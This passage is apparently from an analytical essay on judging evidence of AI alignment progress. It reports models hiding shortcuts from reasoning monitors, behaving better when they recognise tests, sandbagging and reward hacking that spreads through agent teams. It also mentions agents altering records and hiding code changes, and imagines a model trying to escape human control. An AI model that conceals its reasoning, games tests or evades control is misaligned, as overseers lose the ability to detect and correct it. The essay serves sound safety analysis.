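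If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, a year without incidents could result from better containment, even if the models had not improved. An agent's good behaviour while confined is weak evidence of how it would behave unconfined. Containment is easier to judge, because engineers can test it by asking a model to break out. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that more capable agents will require better containment.

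### When the model stops mentioning it

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of problems. If developers penalise a model for discussing shortcuts in this reasoning, it may learn to stop mentioning them while still taking them.

Suppose a model takes 1,000 shortcuts in a set of tasks, mentioning 900 of them in its reasoning and hiding 100. After developers penalise it in this way, it mentions 360 and hides 200. The total has fallen by 44%, but the number of hidden shortcuts has doubled, so a developer who relies on the reasoning to catch misbehaviour is worse off. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a 60% fall and wrongly conclude that the training had removed most of the problem.

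The written reasoning may become less useful even if nobody makes this mistake. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on tools for inspecting a model's internal activity directly. Asking the model is unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and that they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

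Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In an invented example, a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it recognises half of the tests, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 10.5%. If new training only makes it better at spotting tests, so that it recognises 95% of them, the measured rate will drop to about 2%, even though the model will behave no better for its customers.

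Leike has evidence that test recognition did not explain most of the progress in 2025. Anthropic found that one set of training data was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice when it was being tested. When the company removed the data, the model noticed tests less and misbehaved less. If its good scores had come mainly from spotting tests, the scores should have got worse. The check is well designed, but it covers only one model and the kinds of recognition that the researchers could detect.

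Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that attacks a system it knows to be fake may be harmless, or it may have a habit of calling systems fake even when they are real, as Mythos 5 did with the internet.

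Models sometimes misjudge what a test is for. The research group Apollo checked whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would deliberately perform badly. Forkast reports that in one of these tests, the model was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples where it tried to work out what the researchers were measuring. Its behaviour in the samples where it guessed wrong is hard to interpret, because it was trying to game a different test from the one it was given.

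### From the tests to somewhere new

Safety training is most valuable if it works in situations that nobody tested, and researchers at the same company have reached different conclusions about how often it does. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues found several kinds of training that generalized well. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These findings are compatible because *Teaching Claude Why* is largely about the methods that worked best out of many, and it includes some that failed. But Lindsey's remark is a better guide to what to expect from a method that nobody has tested for generalization.

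Working in groups is one of the new situations. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's work. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company could test a model alone, correctly find that it rarely cheats, then put it in a team where it usually does.

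New kinds of misbehaviour also turn up after developers fix old ones. After reporting progress on the original blackmail test, Anthropic published case studies of agents that altered records, hid code changes, mislabelled transcripts and coached a person to act for them. This could mean that the misalignment had shifted to other behaviours, or only that researchers were looking in more places. Researchers could use an ablation to help distinguish these explanations, running the new tests on copies of a model with and without the training that had stopped the blackmail.

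The largest extrapolation is from today's models to much more capable ones. Leike says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Many current methods depend on this, including the advice training, where people can check whether the advice is good. Once people can't understand a model's work, a developer may be unable to tell whether the model is well aligned or just good at appearing so. Today's models can't serve as an untreated comparison for such a model, because the same danger doesn't arise with them.

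A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the good behaviour of current models should change our beliefs about future ones. Suppose someone considers three possibilities equally likely: alignment is easy throughout, it is easy now but becomes hard once models are superhuman, or it is hard already. After a moderate amount of safety work, the chance that current models mostly behave well is 90% in each of the first two cases and 20% in the third. Since current models do mostly behave well, the probabilities become 45%, 45% and 10%. The chance that alignment will be hard for superhuman models, which is the combined probability of the last two cases, falls from 67% to 55%.

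The good behaviour of today's AI systems somewhat favours the optimists, mostly over people who thought alignment would already be failing badly. It doesn't help us choose between Garriga-Alonso's view and Hubinger's, because we would expect it under either.

It is even weaker evidence that safety work has averted a catastrophe. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for faults like blackmail to pose catastrophic risks. If so, there would have been no catastrophe by then even without the safety work, and we can't judge the work or the danger from the absence of one.

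| Evidence | Fewer faults in tests | Less harm in use | A catastrophe averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation of safety training | Strong | Fair, if the benefit appears in very different situations | None yet |
| Differences between developers | Good for which models have fewer faults, weak for why | Weak | None |
| Failures outside the tests | Shows what the tests missed | Good, if investigators can replay them with the safeguard switched on | Can show how one might begin |
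| No catastrophe so far | None | None | Almost none while models could not have caused one |

Future evidence could fill the last column. Suppose a developer caught a highly capable model carrying out a plan to escape human control, and copies of the model without the safeguard completed the plan in a sealed simulation. That evidence would be close to seeing an asteroid on a collision course. Sceptics could still question whether the simulation was realistic, but they would have a specific test to examine.

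Estimates of AI risk depend on assumptions about how much safety work people will do. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* cites the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that the existential risk from misalignment could be as low as 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. He adds that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". The 7% forecast assumes that effort, so it would no longer apply if a government cut its safety budget because 7% sounded low.
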